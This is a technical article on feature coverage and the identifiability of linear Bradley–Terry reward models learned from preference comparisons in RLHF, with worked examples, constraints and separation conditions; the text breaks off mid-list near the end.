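# Feature coverage and the identifiability of linear reward models learned from preference data

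## How a linear reward is learned from comparisons

A reward model is a function that assigns a number, called a reward, to a language model's response to a prompt, with higher rewards for responses that people would prefer. Developers fit this function to many thousands of comparisons, in each of which a person reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. They then train the language model to produce responses with high rewards. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

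Comparisons give information only about the ways in which the compared responses differ. If no pair in the dataset compares a cautious answer with a reckless one, the comparisons do not determine the value of caution, even though the trained model may well write answers of both kinds. Feature coverage is the extent to which the pairs in a dataset differ along each direction on which the reward could depend. The theory of feature coverage is simplest when the reward is a linear function of fixed features.

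### The offline setting

OpenAI's InstructGPT models, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), are an example of learning a reward from comparisons. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on those answers. For a second dataset of about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of nine responses gives 36 pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected response. The researchers fitted a reward model to the pairs, then used it to train the language model on 31,000 prompts without human labels.

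Theoretical work uses a simplified version of this process. A prompt x comes from a fixed distribution, two responses a and a′ come from an existing model, and a label y records which response the annotator preferred. The dataset consists of n such records. The setting is *offline*, meaning that no further comparisons can be collected. The language model is represented as a *policy*, π(a | x), which is a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. The *reference policy*, π_ref, is the model before reward training. Some analyses, including *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025), assume that both responses in every pair come from the reference policy.

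Offline learning is an idealisation. The InstructGPT researchers could repeat the process by collecting comparisons between the newly trained model's responses and fitting a new reward model, and some of their data did come from these later models. But most of it came from the models fine-tuned on the contractors' answers, and the set of pairs is fixed within any one round.

### Why a linear function of features

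Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) explain in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* why giving each response its own score, like a chess player's rating, fails for preference data. Separate scores work well for the chatbot arena, where people vote between the answers of competing language models, because 130 models shared more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model. In a preference dataset, each response usually appears in only one comparison, so N responses yield N/2 comparisons, while estimating N separate scores from random pairs takes at least on the order of N log N. Scores for existing responses also don't help with new ones, which are what the trained model will write.

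So the reward has to depend on something that responses have in common. A *feature map* φ(x, a) represents response a to prompt x by a fixed vector of d numbers, and a *linear reward model* is a weighted sum of them:

r(x, a) = θ·φ(x, a) = θ₁φ₁(x, a) + … + θ_d φ_d(x, a)

The parameter vector θ is the only thing learned. We write θ* for its true value and θ̂ for the estimate. Given θ̂, we can compute a reward for any response, including responses quite unlike those in the dataset. This is convenient, but the rewards computed for such responses may be wrong.

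Getting the features from a language model takes little extra work. The network turns a prompt and response into a long vector, the hidden state, and a last layer turns that vector into scores for the next token. The InstructGPT researchers removed this last layer and trained the remaining network to output a single number. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the most common construction as a small linear head on top of the language model, which takes a weighted sum of the entries of the final hidden state. If φ is the hidden state and θ is the vector of weights, this sum is the formula above, up to a constant that doesn't affect comparisons.

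In practice, φ is usually not fixed, because developers normally train the rest of the network together with the head, so φ changes while they fit θ. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, accordingly count both among the trainable parameters. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, hold φ fixed for their theoretical analysis and acknowledge in a footnote that InstructGPT did not. Some researchers do freeze the features. *Reusing Embeddings* (2025) recommends this because experiments then need no large GPUs and are easier to reproduce, but even its sample code suggests a small neural network on top of the frozen features instead of the single linear layer used in the theory. A strictly linear reward model therefore approximates what most developers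 train, and experiments are needed to determine how closely. Its advantage is that, with φ fixed, one can work out mathematically exactly what can be learned from a given dataset.

### From preferences to a likelihood

The contractors who labelled InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so a model of their choices has to be probabilistic. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace to Zermelo's 1929 work on playing strengths and Bradley and Terry's 1952 formalisation. Each contestant i has a positive strength pᵢ, and i beats j with probability pᵢ/(pᵢ + pⱼ). If we write each strength as pᵢ = e^(rᵢ), where rᵢ is the contestant's score, and divide the top and bottom of the fraction by e^(rᵢ), the probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. It equals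 σ(rᵢ − rⱼ), where σ(t) = 1/(1+e^(−t)) is the logistic function.

For a linear reward that difference takes a simple form. Let z = φ(x, a) − φ(x, a′) be the *feature difference*, the feature vector of one response minus that of the response with which the annotator compared it. The *reward difference* is then θ·z, and

P(annotator prefers a to a′) = σ(θ·z)

When two responses have equal reward, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A reward difference of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance, and a difference of 3 gives it 95%.

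This is an assumption about people, and Sun and colleagues give one set of conditions that would justify it: each response has a definite value, each annotator adds a private bias to it, and the difference between the biases on the two responses follows a logistic distribution. A Gaussian distribution would give a slightly different curve but would not improve coverage, because the model would still depend on θ only through θ·z. Fang and colleagues point to a more serious limitation: the model ranks everything on one scale, so it cannot represent cyclic preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A.

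To fit θ, let yᵢ be 1 if the annotator chose the first response of pair i and 0 otherwise. The log-likelihood of the dataset is the sum over all pairs of

yᵢ log σ(θ·zᵢ) + (1 − yᵢ) log σ(−θ·zᵢ)

and θ̂ is a vector that makes the sum as large as possible. This is ordinary logistic regression with feature differences as inputs, a method that Sun and colleagues date to Springall's work of 1973. The sum is concave in θ, so a search for the maximum cannot get stuck on a lesser peak. It may fail to have a finite maximum, however. As Fang and colleagues note of the original model, a contestant who wins every match gets an estimated score of infinity. The linear version runs into the same difficulty if some θ ranks every pair in the dataset just as the annotators did. Zhu and colleagues avoid it by capping the length of θ. Fresh labels for the same pairs would usually cure it too, since sooner or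 later some annotator will disagree.

The other difficulty is that whatever two responses have in common cancels out of z, and no number of labels can fix this. Some of this cancelling is harmless. Adding to the reward a term c(x) that depends only on the prompt does not change any preferences, as *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) notes, and it does not change which response to each prompt is best. The InstructGPT researchers shifted their rewards so that the contractors' own answers scored zero on average. But a feature can vary widely across the dataset and still never vary within a pair. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of secular and traditional values. If the two responses in each pair are both secular or both traditional, the dataset cannot measure a preference between these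 values, however many examples it has of each.

### The directions that a dataset covers

With two features, detail and courtesy, each response can be drawn as a point in the plane, with detail on the horizontal axis and courtesy on the vertical. A comparison is then an arrow, z, from one point to another. If the two responses in every pair differ only in detail, all the arrows are horizontal, even if the points are spread across the plane. The weight on courtesy, θ₂, then drops out of every term of the likelihood.

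The arrows can also lie along a line that is not one of the axes. Suppose the more detailed response is always more courteous too, by the same amount. Every arrow is then a multiple of (1, 1), and the labels depend only on θ₁ + θ₂. Annotators who cared only about detail would give the same labels as annotators who cared equally strongly, but only about courtesy, so the data carry no information about the difference θ₁ − θ₂.

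With thousands of features nobody can draw the arrows, but a matrix does the same job. The *difference covariance* is the average of z zᵀ over the dataset,

Σ_D = (1/n)(z₁z₁ᵀ + … + zₙzₙᵀ)

where z zᵀ is the d-by-d table whose entry in row j and column k is the product of the jth and kth entries of z. Despite its name it is not centred: the formula does not subtract the mean of the zᵢ. Subtracting it would be a mistake. If every pair showed the same difference z, the centred covariance would be zero, although the labels would be informative about θ·z. The labels do not enter Σ_D at all, so a developer can compute it before paying anyone to annotate.

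Three terms from linear algebra describe what the matrix contains.

- The *range* of Σ_D, also called its column space, is the set of all vectors that the matrix can produce. It consists of all combinations of the feature differences in the data.
- The *null space* is the set of vectors v for which Σ_D v = 0. These are the directions in which no compared pair differs, so that v·zᵢ = 0 for every i.
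- The *rank* is the number of independent directions in the range. Rank and null-space dimension add up to d.

Because Σ_D is symmetric, its range and null space are perpendicular, and every vector can be written in exactly one way as the sum of a vector from each. In the detail-and-courtesy case, two comparisons with z₁ = (1, 1) and z₂ = (2, 2) give a Σ_D whose four entries are all 2.5. This matrix has rank 1, its range is the line spanned by (1, 1), and its null space is the line spanned by (1, −1).

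For example, if clubs in one sports league never play clubs in another, results within the leagues cannot be used to rank a club from one against a club from the other. More generally, Fang and colleagues state that the original Bradley–Terry model, which gives each contestant a separate score, can produce a global ranking only if the graph of who has played whom is connected.

Theorists need a measure of error that respects this geometry, and they use the *semi-norm*

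‖v‖_Σ = √(vᵀ Σ v)

The squared semi-norm ‖v‖²_{Σ_D} is the average of (v·zᵢ)² over the dataset. Unlike a norm, a semi-norm can be zero for nonzero vectors, and ‖v‖_{Σ_D} is zero exactly when v is in the null space of Σ_D. In the example, (1, 1) has a semi-norm of √10, and (1, −1) has a semi-norm of 0 although its ordinary length is √2. The semi-norm of the estimation error θ̂ − θ* is the root-mean-square error of the reward difference on the pairs in the dataset.

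More data can reduce this error. Zhu and colleagues show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the semi-norm of θ̂ − θ* is at most a constant times √((d + log(1/δ))/n), where the constant depends on how large the rewards may be. However, the bound does not limit error in directions that the training comparisons don't cover. Suppose the true parameter is θ* = (1, 1) and there are enough labels to fix θ₁ + θ₂ = 2 exactly. The estimate θ̂ = (6, −4) then has zero error in the semi-norm. But for a new pair whose responses differ only by one unit of courtesy, z = (0, 1), the true reward difference is 1 in favour of the more courteous response, while the estimated difference is 4 against it.

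In practice coverage is a matter of degree, and it depends heavily on where the responses come from. Movva and colleagues compared PRISM and Community Alignment, two datasets whose annotators had the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses were sampled independently from 21 language models, and the paired responses differ mostly in style, tone and whether the model answers at all. Community Alignment's responses came from a single model prompted for four candidates with "diverse values", and they differ in substance, for instance in how much they stress sustainability. Some features also vary much more often than others. Paired responses differ in markdown formatting in 45% of the chatbot arena examples, but they differ in whether they give a substantive answer about abortion in only 4% of the PRISM examples.

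### What the policy does with the reward

How much an uncovered direction matters depends on the policy that developers train on the reward. The simplest to analyse is the *greedy policy*, which answers each prompt x with the response a that has the highest estimated reward, θ̂·φ(x, a). Zhu and colleagues judge a learned reward by how far the greedy policy falls short of the best possible policy. The greedy policy selects from all available responses, including those unlike anything in the dataset. With θ̂ = (6, −4), it will give up courtesy for detail wherever it can, based on a weight that no annotator's choice supports.

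InstructGPT's training was less single-minded. Its objective subtracts from the reward a penalty for departing from the reference policy, and the researchers added the penalty to counter overoptimisation, in which the learned reward keeps rising while the true one falls. A *KL-regularised policy* maximises

(average of θ̂·φ(x, a) under π) − β KL(π‖π_ref)

where the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(π‖π_ref) is the average, over responses drawn from π, of log(π(a | x)/π_ref(a | x)), and β > 0 sets the strength of the penalty. The maximiser has a closed form, which is also the starting point for direct preference optimisation, a method that *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives from it: π(a | x) is proportional to π_ref(a | x)·e^(θ̂·φ(x, a)/β). Two responses that are equally likely under the reference policy and differ by 1 in estimated reward end up with odds of about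 2.7 to 1 when β = 1, and about 148 to 1 when β = 0.2. As β shrinks, the policy approaches the greedy one, at least among responses that the reference policy could have produced. (The word "greedy" has a second use. In *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) it means taking the estimated reward at face value, without a margin for uncertainty, and the resulting policy still carries a KL penalty.)

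Either way, the trained policy draws on rewards for responses that no annotator has compared. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the inference behind those rewards as "underdetermined outside the coverage of the data", which is hard to contest as a general statement. Researchers disagree, however, about what counts as coverage and how much is needed to trust the learned reward on responses outside the data. The literature review in *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (2026) cites one group that argues a KL penalty does not prevent overoptimisation when the data cover only a single policy. It cites another that proves the plain estimate suffices under such a penalty, though this introduces a factor that grows exponentially with the range of the reward divided by β.

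## Which reward differences the data determine

All sides in the dispute over how much coverage is enough accept the same algebra. It describes an ideal case in which annotators have labelled every pair in the dataset so often that we know each preference probability exactly. Real preference data are far from this ideal, since a typical pair has only one label. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) points out that a single label conveys the direction of a preference but not its strength. The ideal case is still worth studying because it has no sampling error, so if a reward difference remains unknown there, more labels on the same pairs will not reveal it.

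### The theorem and its proof

A reward difference θ·z is *identifiable* if all parameter vectors that produce the same probabilities on the dataset's pairs also agree on θ·z. For a linear reward under the Bradley–Terry model, the following holds:

θ·z is identifiable if and only if z lies in the range of Σ_D.

The preference probability for a single pair determines its reward difference, because the logistic function σ is strictly increasing and we can invert it. If annotators prefer the first response of pair i with probability pᵢ, then θ·zᵢ = log(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)). A probability of 0.881 corresponds to a reward difference of 2, and a probability of 0.731 to a difference of 1.

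If we know the reward differences θ·z₁, …, θ·zₙ, then we also know θ·z for any linear combination z = c₁z₁ + … + cₙzₙ, because θ·z = c₁(θ·z₁) + … + cₙ(θ·zₙ). This holds even if no annotator has ever seen a pair with feature difference z.

The range of Σ_D is the set of linear combinations of the zᵢ. The null space is the set of vectors v perpendicular to every zᵢ, because vᵀΣ_D v is the average of (v·zᵢ)², which is zero only if every term is zero. Since Σ_D is symmetric, its range is the set of all vectors perpendicular to the null space, which is the span of the zᵢ.

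It remains to show that nothing outside the range is identifiable. Any z outside the range can be written as z_R + z_N, where z_R lies in the range and z_N is a nonzero vector in the null space. Replacing θ by θ + t·z_N, for some number t, leaves every θ·zᵢ the same because z_N is perpendicular to each zᵢ, so every probability also stays the same. But the reward difference on z, θ·z, changes by t times the squared length of z_N. Since t can be any number, θ·z can take any value, so the data place no limit on it.

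The whole vector θ is identifiable when every direction lies in the range, so the null space contains only the zero vector. This requires d pairs with linearly independent feature differences, and d is in the thousands for a reward model built on a language model's hidden state. Otherwise, only a further constraint on θ can make it unique.

The proof's only assumptions about σ are that it is known and strictly increasing. The theorem may not apply if people choose in some altogether different way. Knowing σ includes knowing the scale of the noise. Li and Xu (2026), in *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model with Parametric Multivariate Utility*, divide the reward difference by a noise scale and observe that multiplying both θ and this scale by the same positive number leaves every probability unchanged. They therefore fix the scale in advance, usually at 1. Comparisons identify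 the reward in units of annotator noise, but the sign of a reward difference and the ratio of two reward differences do not depend on the choice of unit.

### Estimable functions

Statisticians usually credit this condition to R. C. Bose's 1944 work on linear estimation. In linear regression, each outcome is a weighted sum of the inputs plus noise, so the vector of outcomes y has mean Xβ, where each row of X holds the inputs for one observation and β holds the unknown coefficients. When one input is always a linear combination of the others, the data cannot determine every coefficient, but they may still determine certain combinations of the coefficients, called *estimable functions*.

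Alalouf and Styan (1979), in *Characterizations of Estimability in the General Linear Model*, give the standard definition that Aβ is estimable if some matrix B makes the mean of By equal to Aβ. A single combination a·β is therefore estimable if some weighted sum of outcomes, b·y, has mean a·β for every β. The mean of b·y is (Xᵀb)·β, so a must equal Xᵀb, which makes it a linear combination of the rows of X. The manual for the statistics package SAS notes that the rows of XᵀX span the same space as the rows of X. If the rows of X are feature differences, XᵀX is n times Σ_D, so the condition on a is the same as the condition on z above.

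*Projection matrices and the sweep operator* (2024) states the same condition in terms of the null space of X, calling a linear function estimable if its coefficient vector is orthogonal to that space. It also groups the parameter vectors into cosets, whose members differ only by a vector in the null space. The only meaningful linear functions are those that are constant on each coset. For preference data, each coset is a set of reward functions that assign the same reward difference to every comparison in the dataset.

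The correspondence is not exact. A preference label has mean σ(θ·z) instead of θ·z, and since σ stays between 0 and 1, no weighted sum of labels is an unbiased estimate of a reward difference for every θ. Reward differences are therefore not estimable in the strict sense of the 1979 definition, but the condition on z carries over.

### An example with three features

Suppose a reward depends on a response's accuracy, length and number of citations. In half of the comparisons, one response is one unit more accurate and one unit longer than the other, so z = (1, 1, 0). In the other half, the responses differ only by one citation, so z = (0, 0, 1). The data include no comparison between a shorter, more accurate response and a longer, less accurate one.

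The difference covariance Σ_D has the rows (½, ½, 0), (½, ½, 0) and (0, 0, ½). Its null space consists of the multiples of (1, −1, 0), the direction in which accuracy rises as length falls.

The reward function with θ = (2, 0, 1) describes annotators who care about accuracy and citations but not length, while θ′ = (0, 2, 1) describes annotators who care about length and citations but not accuracy. Both give a reward difference of 2 on the first kind of pair and 1 on the second. They therefore predict the same preference probabilities, 0.881 and 0.731, and no number of such comparisons can distinguish them.

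The two parameter vectors also agree about some pairs that are not in the data. Suppose one response is two units more accurate and two units longer than another, but has one fewer citation. Then z = (2, 2, −1) = 2(1, 1, 0) − (0, 0, 1), and the reward difference is 2·2 − 1 = 3 under either vector. We can confidently predict that about 95% of annotators would prefer the first response, although none of them has judged such a pair.

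The two reward functions disagree on z = (1, −1, 0), which represents a response that is one unit more accurate and one unit shorter. θ gives a reward difference of 2, while θ′ gives −2. A policy trained on θ would write short, accurate answers, and one trained on θ′ would write long, inaccurate ones.

In fact there are infinitely many candidates. The parameter vectors that fit the probabilities are those of the form (1 + s, 1 − s, 1) for any number s, with s = 1 giving θ and s = −1 giving θ′. On a new pair with z = (z₁, z₂, z₃), the reward difference is

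z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + s(z₁ − z₂)

which is free of s only if z₁ = z₂. So these data determine the reward difference for any two responses whose gap in accuracy equals their gap in length, and for no others.

The data may not determine the sign of the reward difference even for pairs that nearly meet this condition. On z = (3, 1, 0), where accuracy rises by much more than length, θ gives 6 and θ′ gives 2, so both rank the same response higher. But s = −3 fits the data equally well and gives −2, which reverses the ranking. Ruling out s = −3 requires information beyond the data. For instance, if we knew that the norm of the parameter vector was at most √5, then s would have to lie between −1 and 1, and the reward difference on (3, 1, 0) would have to lie between 2 and 6. This bound and the data would together determine the sign on (3, 1, 0), but the sign on (1, −1, 0) would still be undetermined.

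### Differences, not features

The theorem concerns whether the data cover a pair of responses, which can have a different answer from whether they cover a single response.

Suppose there are two features, and every comparison in the dataset is between a response with φ = (1, 1) and a response with φ = (1, 0). The feature difference is always (0, 1), so the range of Σ_D consists of the multiples of (0, 1). Neither (1, 1) nor (1, 0) is in this range, so the data don't determine the reward of either response, θ₁ + θ₂ or θ₁. They do determine the difference between the rewards, which is θ₂. A requirement that each response's features lie in the range would reject this dataset, even though knowing θ₂ is enough to choose between the two responses.

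Checking features instead of their differences can also overstate coverage. No comparison in the data carries any information about θ₁, yet the average of φφᵀ over these responses has rows (1, ½) and (½, ½), and this matrix has full rank. A developer who checked it would wrongly conclude that the data cover both features.

The average reward of a policy is θ times the average feature vector of its responses, so one policy outperforms another by θ·u, where u is the difference between their average feature vectors. The data determine this amount when u lies in the range. This can be true even when the data don't determine the gain on any individual response. In the three-feature example, a new policy might improve accuracy by one unit on half of the prompts and add one unit of length on the other half. The gain is θ₁ on the first half and θ₂ on the second, and the data determine neither. But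 u = (½, ½, 0) is in the range, so the data do determine the average gain, which is ½(θ₁ + θ₂) = 1. Under θ, the policy gains 2 on the accuracy prompts and 0 on the length prompts, and under θ′ these two values are swapped.

### One score per response

The original Bradley–Terry model, which gives each item its own score, is a special case of the linear model. With N items, φ for item i is eᵢ, the vector with a 1 in position i and 0 elsewhere. The parameter vector is then the list of scores, and a comparison of items i and j has z = eᵢ − eⱼ.

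In this case, the comparisons form a graph with a point for each item and a line between any two items that someone has compared. Then Σ_D is the *graph Laplacian* divided by the number of comparisons. Each diagonal entry is the share of comparisons that include that item, and the entry for items i and j is minus the share of comparisons between those two. For any vector v, vᵀΣ_D v is the average of (vᵢ − vⱼ)² over the comparisons. It is zero only if v takes the same value at both ends of every line, and hence throughout each connected piece of the graph.

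The null space has one dimension for each connected piece of the graph. If the graph is in one piece, the only null direction is (1, …, 1), which raises every score equally. We can then compare any two items by adding the gaps along a path between them. For example, the gap between A and C is the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. If the graph is in several pieces, like sports leagues whose clubs never meet, we can raise all the scores in one piece by the same amount without changing any probability.

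Preference datasets are the extreme case because each response usually appears in only one comparison. The graph then consists of isolated pairs, and the data determine only the reward differences within those pairs, even if the preference probabilities are known exactly. If annotators compare only responses to the same prompt, the graph has at least as many connected components as there are prompts, however many labels each prompt receives.

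### Features shared between responses

When alternatives share features, the data can determine the reward difference between two alternatives that no chain of comparisons connects. Li and Xu give a small example with four alternatives, whose feature vectors are (0, 0), (1, 1), (0, 1) and (1, 0). A decision maker compares the first with the second and the third with the fourth, so the comparison graph has two disconnected parts. The first comparison has z = (1, 1), up to sign, and the second has z = (1, −1). The probabilities therefore determine θ₁ + θ₂ and θ₁ − θ₂, which together give both weights. The third alternative differs from the first by z = (0, 1), which is half of (1, 1) minus half of (1, −1), so the data also determine its advantage over the first, θ₂.

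Their general condition can be stated without Σ_D. It uses a table of features with one row per alternative, plus an added column for each connected piece of the graph, with a 1 for each alternative in that piece and a 0 for the rest. Without further constraints on θ, the comparisons identify it if and only if all the columns of the enlarged table are linearly independent. If the columns were dependent, some combination of features would be constant within each piece and would cancel out of every comparison, which is the null-space condition again. Σ_D can also be written as ΦᵀLΦ, where Φ is the table of features and L is the Laplacian divided by the number of comparisons, so what the comparisons reveal depends on the features as well as on which alternatives were compared.

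A connected graph is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient once responses share features. Suppose three responses have features (0, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1), and annotators compare the first with the second and the second with the third. The graph is connected, so we can rank these three. But the feature differences are (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), as in the running example, and the null direction (1, −1, 0) remains. If the language model writes a new response with features (1, 0, 0), we cannot rank it against the other three from these data.

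We can use the comparison of the third and fourth alternatives to learn about the first and second only because we assume that the same two weights apply to all four. If we also give each response a private score, added to its weighted features, this benefit disappears. Fang and colleagues note that when features stay fixed from one comparison to the next, the private scores can absorb them entirely, because we can offset any change in θ by adjusting the scores. Li and Xu show how additional constraints restore uniqueness when the comparison graph is connected. But if each response appears in only one comparison, the graph consists of separate pairs, and inference relies heavily on the assumption that the features explain the whole reward.

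### Constraints that select one θ

When the data leave θ undetermined, a common response is to add a normalising constraint. This is harmless when the model has one score per item. The scores can then shift only by a common constant, so setting one item's score to zero, or requiring the scores to sum to zero, does not change the difference between any two items. Wu, Junker and Niezink (2022), in *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models*, show that, given enough comparisons, a linear constraint α·θ = 0 makes the scores unique if the entries of α do not sum to zero. If they do, adding a constant to every score still satisfies the constraint. Wu et al. recommend requiring the scores to sum to zero, because this minimises the total variance of the estimated scores. If one item's score is set to zero instead and that item is badly chosen, uncertainty about it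 spreads to all the others.

Zhu and colleagues adopt the same constraint for linear rewards with arbitrary features, requiring the entries of θ to sum to zero "to ensure the identifiability" of the true parameter. The constraint seems to be carried over from the one-score case, which their analysis generalises, but it does not ensure identifiability in general.

A constraint can remove a null direction only if moving in that direction would violate it. In the running example, the null direction is (1, −1, 0). Its entries sum to zero, so moving θ along it doesn't change the sum of θ's entries, and a sum-to-zero constraint can't remove it. Both θ = (2, 0, −2) and θ′ = (0, 2, −2), which describe annotators who dislike citations, satisfy the constraint. They predict the same probabilities, 0.881 and 0.119, on the two kinds of pair, but give opposite reward differences, 2 and −2, on (1, −1, 0).

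The sum-to-zero constraint can also exclude the true parameter vector. With the original probabilities of 0.881 and 0.731, every vector that fits has the form (1 + s, 1 − s, 1), so its entries sum to 3 and no vector that satisfies the constraint fits. In the one-score model the constraint only picks a zero point, but here it requires the weight on citations to be the negative of the combined weight on accuracy and length, which is a substantive assumption about what people like.

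The error bound in Zhu and colleagues' analysis does not need θ to be unique. It measures error in the semi-norm of Σ_D, which is zero along null directions, and they allow any maximiser of the likelihood when there are several. But the stated purpose of the constraint might lead a reader to think that an assumption can guarantee identifiability, whatever the data.

Other constraints do make θ unique in the example. Here are three of them, with the parameter vector that each selects:

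| Constraint | Selected θ | Reward difference on (2, 2, −1) | Reward difference on (1, −1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length has no value (θ₂ = 0) | (2, 0, 1) | 3 | 2 |
| Accuracy has no value (θ₁ = 0) | (0, 2, 1) | 3 | −2 |
| Accuracy and length have equal value (θ₁ = θ₂) | (1, 1, 1) | 3 | 0 |

All three fit the data perfectly. The identifiable reward difference is 3 under each of them, while the other difference depends on the constraint. The third constraint applies a general method from Li and Xu, who show that setting the null component of θ to zero always yields a unique parameter vector with the same probabilities. This is a sound way to choose a representative vector, but it is not evidence that annotators value accuracy and length equally.

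Even when developers set no explicit constraint, the training procedure determines the null component of θ. Maximising the log-likelihood by gradient ascent changes θ at each step by a weighted sum of the feature differences, with weight yᵢ − σ(θ·zᵢ) on zᵢ. Each step lies in the range of Σ_D, so the null component keeps its initial value. In the example, training that starts from zero ends near (1, 1, 1). Training that starts from (3, 0, 0) ends near (2.5, −0.5, 1), and the reward difference on (1, −1, 0) is 3, the same as before training. Ridge regularisation, which penalises the length of θ, instead drives the null component to zero. Either way, the software returns a single vector, and the output doesn't show which weights came from annotators.

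### Features that depend only on the prompt

Some null directions are harmless. A feature that depends only on the prompt, such as its language or topic, cancels out of every comparison between responses to that prompt. If we add the prompt's difficulty to the example as a fourth feature, the feature differences become (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0).

The null space now contains both (1, −1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1), but only the first is a concern, because the weight on difficulty never affects a choice between responses to the same prompt. The secular and traditional values in Movva and colleagues' example differ from difficulty because a trained policy can move towards either set of values but cannot change the difficulty of the question it answers.

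The weight on a prompt-only feature matters once someone compares rewards across prompts. For example, a developer might drop every prompt whose best response scores below some threshold, or conclude from average rewards that the model is better at chemistry than at law. Within-prompt comparisons cannot support either use, but comparisons between responses to different prompts could, since the fourth entry of z need not then be zero. Zhu and colleagues remark in a footnote that their results extend easily to such comparisons, and Sun and colleagues argue that keeping to a single prompt has no inherent advantage.

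Information about the prompt can also affect reward differences when it is combined with a feature of the response. For example, people may value citations more in answers to medical questions. A feature that records only the prompt's topic cannot express this, but the number of citations multiplied by an indicator for medical prompts can. This product differs between two responses to a medical question when their citation counts differ. Its weight is identifiable if the dataset contains suitable pairs on both medical and other prompts. Each such product adds a direction that the data must cover.

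### Labels that are perfectly separated

The analysis so far assumes exact probabilities. With a finite number of labels, the likelihood can again have no finite maximizer, even if Σ_D has no null space.

If annotators label ten of the earlier pairs that differ by one citation, and prefer the response with the extra citation every time, the likelihood of their labels is σ(θ₃)¹⁰. This is about 0.28 at θ₃ = 2, 0.94 at 5 and 0.9995 at 10. It keeps rising as θ₃ increases, so the maximum-likelihood estimate diverges to infinity. If one of the ten labels favoured the other response instead, the estimate would be log 9, or about 2.2.

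Such a run of agreement can plausibly occur by chance when there are few labels. When the true weight on citations is 1, ten labels all favour the extra citation about 4% of the time. For the pairs with z = (1, 1, 0), where the true reward difference is 2, ten labels all agree 28% of the time. With a hundred labels for each kind of pair, the chance of complete agreement is negligible.

For one score per item, L. R. Ford found the precise condition for a finite estimate in 1957, and Wu and colleagues restate it. However we divide the items into two non-empty groups, some item in the second group must have beaten some item in the first. Equivalently, if we draw an arrow from the winner to the loser of each comparison, there must be a path along the arrows from every item to every other. This is stricter than connectedness. If A always beats B and B always beats C, the graph is connected and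 exact probabilities would determine all the differences, but no path leads back from C to A, so the scores have no finite estimate. Wu and colleagues explain that the condition fails either when the annotators never compared some group of items with the rest, or when they made such comparisons but never preferred an item in the group to one outside it. The differences are unidentifiable only in the first case.

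Albert and Anderson (1984) gave the general conditions under which logistic regression has a finite maximum-likelihood estimate. For preference data, let each zᵢ be the features of the preferred response minus those of the rejected one. The labels are completely separated if some vector v has v·zᵢ > 0 for every i, so that v ranks every pair as the annotators did. They are quasi-completely separated if some v has v·zᵢ ≥ 0 for every i, with equality for some pairs but not all. In either case, the likelihood keeps increasing as we add larger multiples of v to θ, so a finite estimate exists only when there is no such v, a condition called overlap. If the annotators disagreed about the other pairs, the ten citation labels produce quasi-complete separation with v = (0, 0, 1).

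Reward models with many features are especially prone to separation. If the feature differences in a dataset are linearly independent, which requires at least as many features as pairs, we can choose θ to give each pair any reward difference, including one that matches its label. The data are then separated whichever responses the annotators prefer.

Under both separation and missing coverage, the likelihood has no unique finite maximiser. The likelihood is flat along a null direction but rises along a separating direction, so in the second case the labels are evidence for one sign over the other. For any fixed set of pairs that identifies θ, Li and Xu derive a number of labels above which a unique finite estimate exists with high probability.

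The usual remedies can hide the distinction. A ridge penalty or a cap on the length of θ produces a finite estimate in both cases. Firth's correction, a penalty that grows without bound as θ does, guarantees a finite estimate for separated labels provided that the pairs identify θ. But Li and Xu warn that while the labels remain separated, the size of the estimate in the separating direction depends mainly on the strength of the penalty. In the citation example, halving the penalty will increase the estimated value of citations even though the labels are the same.

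## The case for covering every direction

The strictest coverage requirement for preference data is the full-rank condition. Σ_D must have no null space, so that exact preference probabilities determine the whole vector θ*.

The best argument for the full-rank condition is that when developers pay for labels, they seldom know how they will use the reward. They may train one policy on it, then another with a weaker KL penalty, then a third from a newer base model on different prompts. Each policy will choose between responses that differ in new ways, and a full-rank dataset determines the reward differences for all of them. Yin, Duan and colleagues (2022) defend a full-rank assumption on these grounds in *Near-optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Representation*, for data that contain rewards instead of comparisons. Their guarantee compares the learned policy with all other policies,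 so the data have to explore every feature dimension. They acknowledge that a weaker assumption would be enough for a comparison with the best policy alone.

Full rank also makes it possible to read the reward weight by weight. In the running example, whose features are accuracy, length and citations, pairs with z = (1, 1, 0) and z = (0, 0, 1) cannot distinguish θ = (2, 0, 1) from θ′ = (0, 2, 1). Now add some pairs with z = (1, 0, 0), in which one response is more accurate and nothing else differs. Annotators described by θ prefer the more accurate response 88% of the time, and annotators described by θ′ only 50% of the time. The data now identify all three weights, and a developer can check whether the reward favours length for its own sake. (This benefit is largest for features that someone chose and named. The entries of a language model's hidden state have no such labels.)

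### From parameter error to reward error

With a finite number of labels, θ̂ only approximates θ*. Zhu and colleagues prove that for any λ > 0, with probability at least 1 − δ,

‖θ̂ − θ*‖_{Σ_D+λI} ≤ C·√( (d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n) + λB² )

This is the full form of the bound given earlier. As before, n is the number of comparisons and d the number of features. The other symbols are:

- C, a fixed constant whose value the lemma does not give
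- B, the greatest length allowed for θ, which applies to both θ* and θ̂
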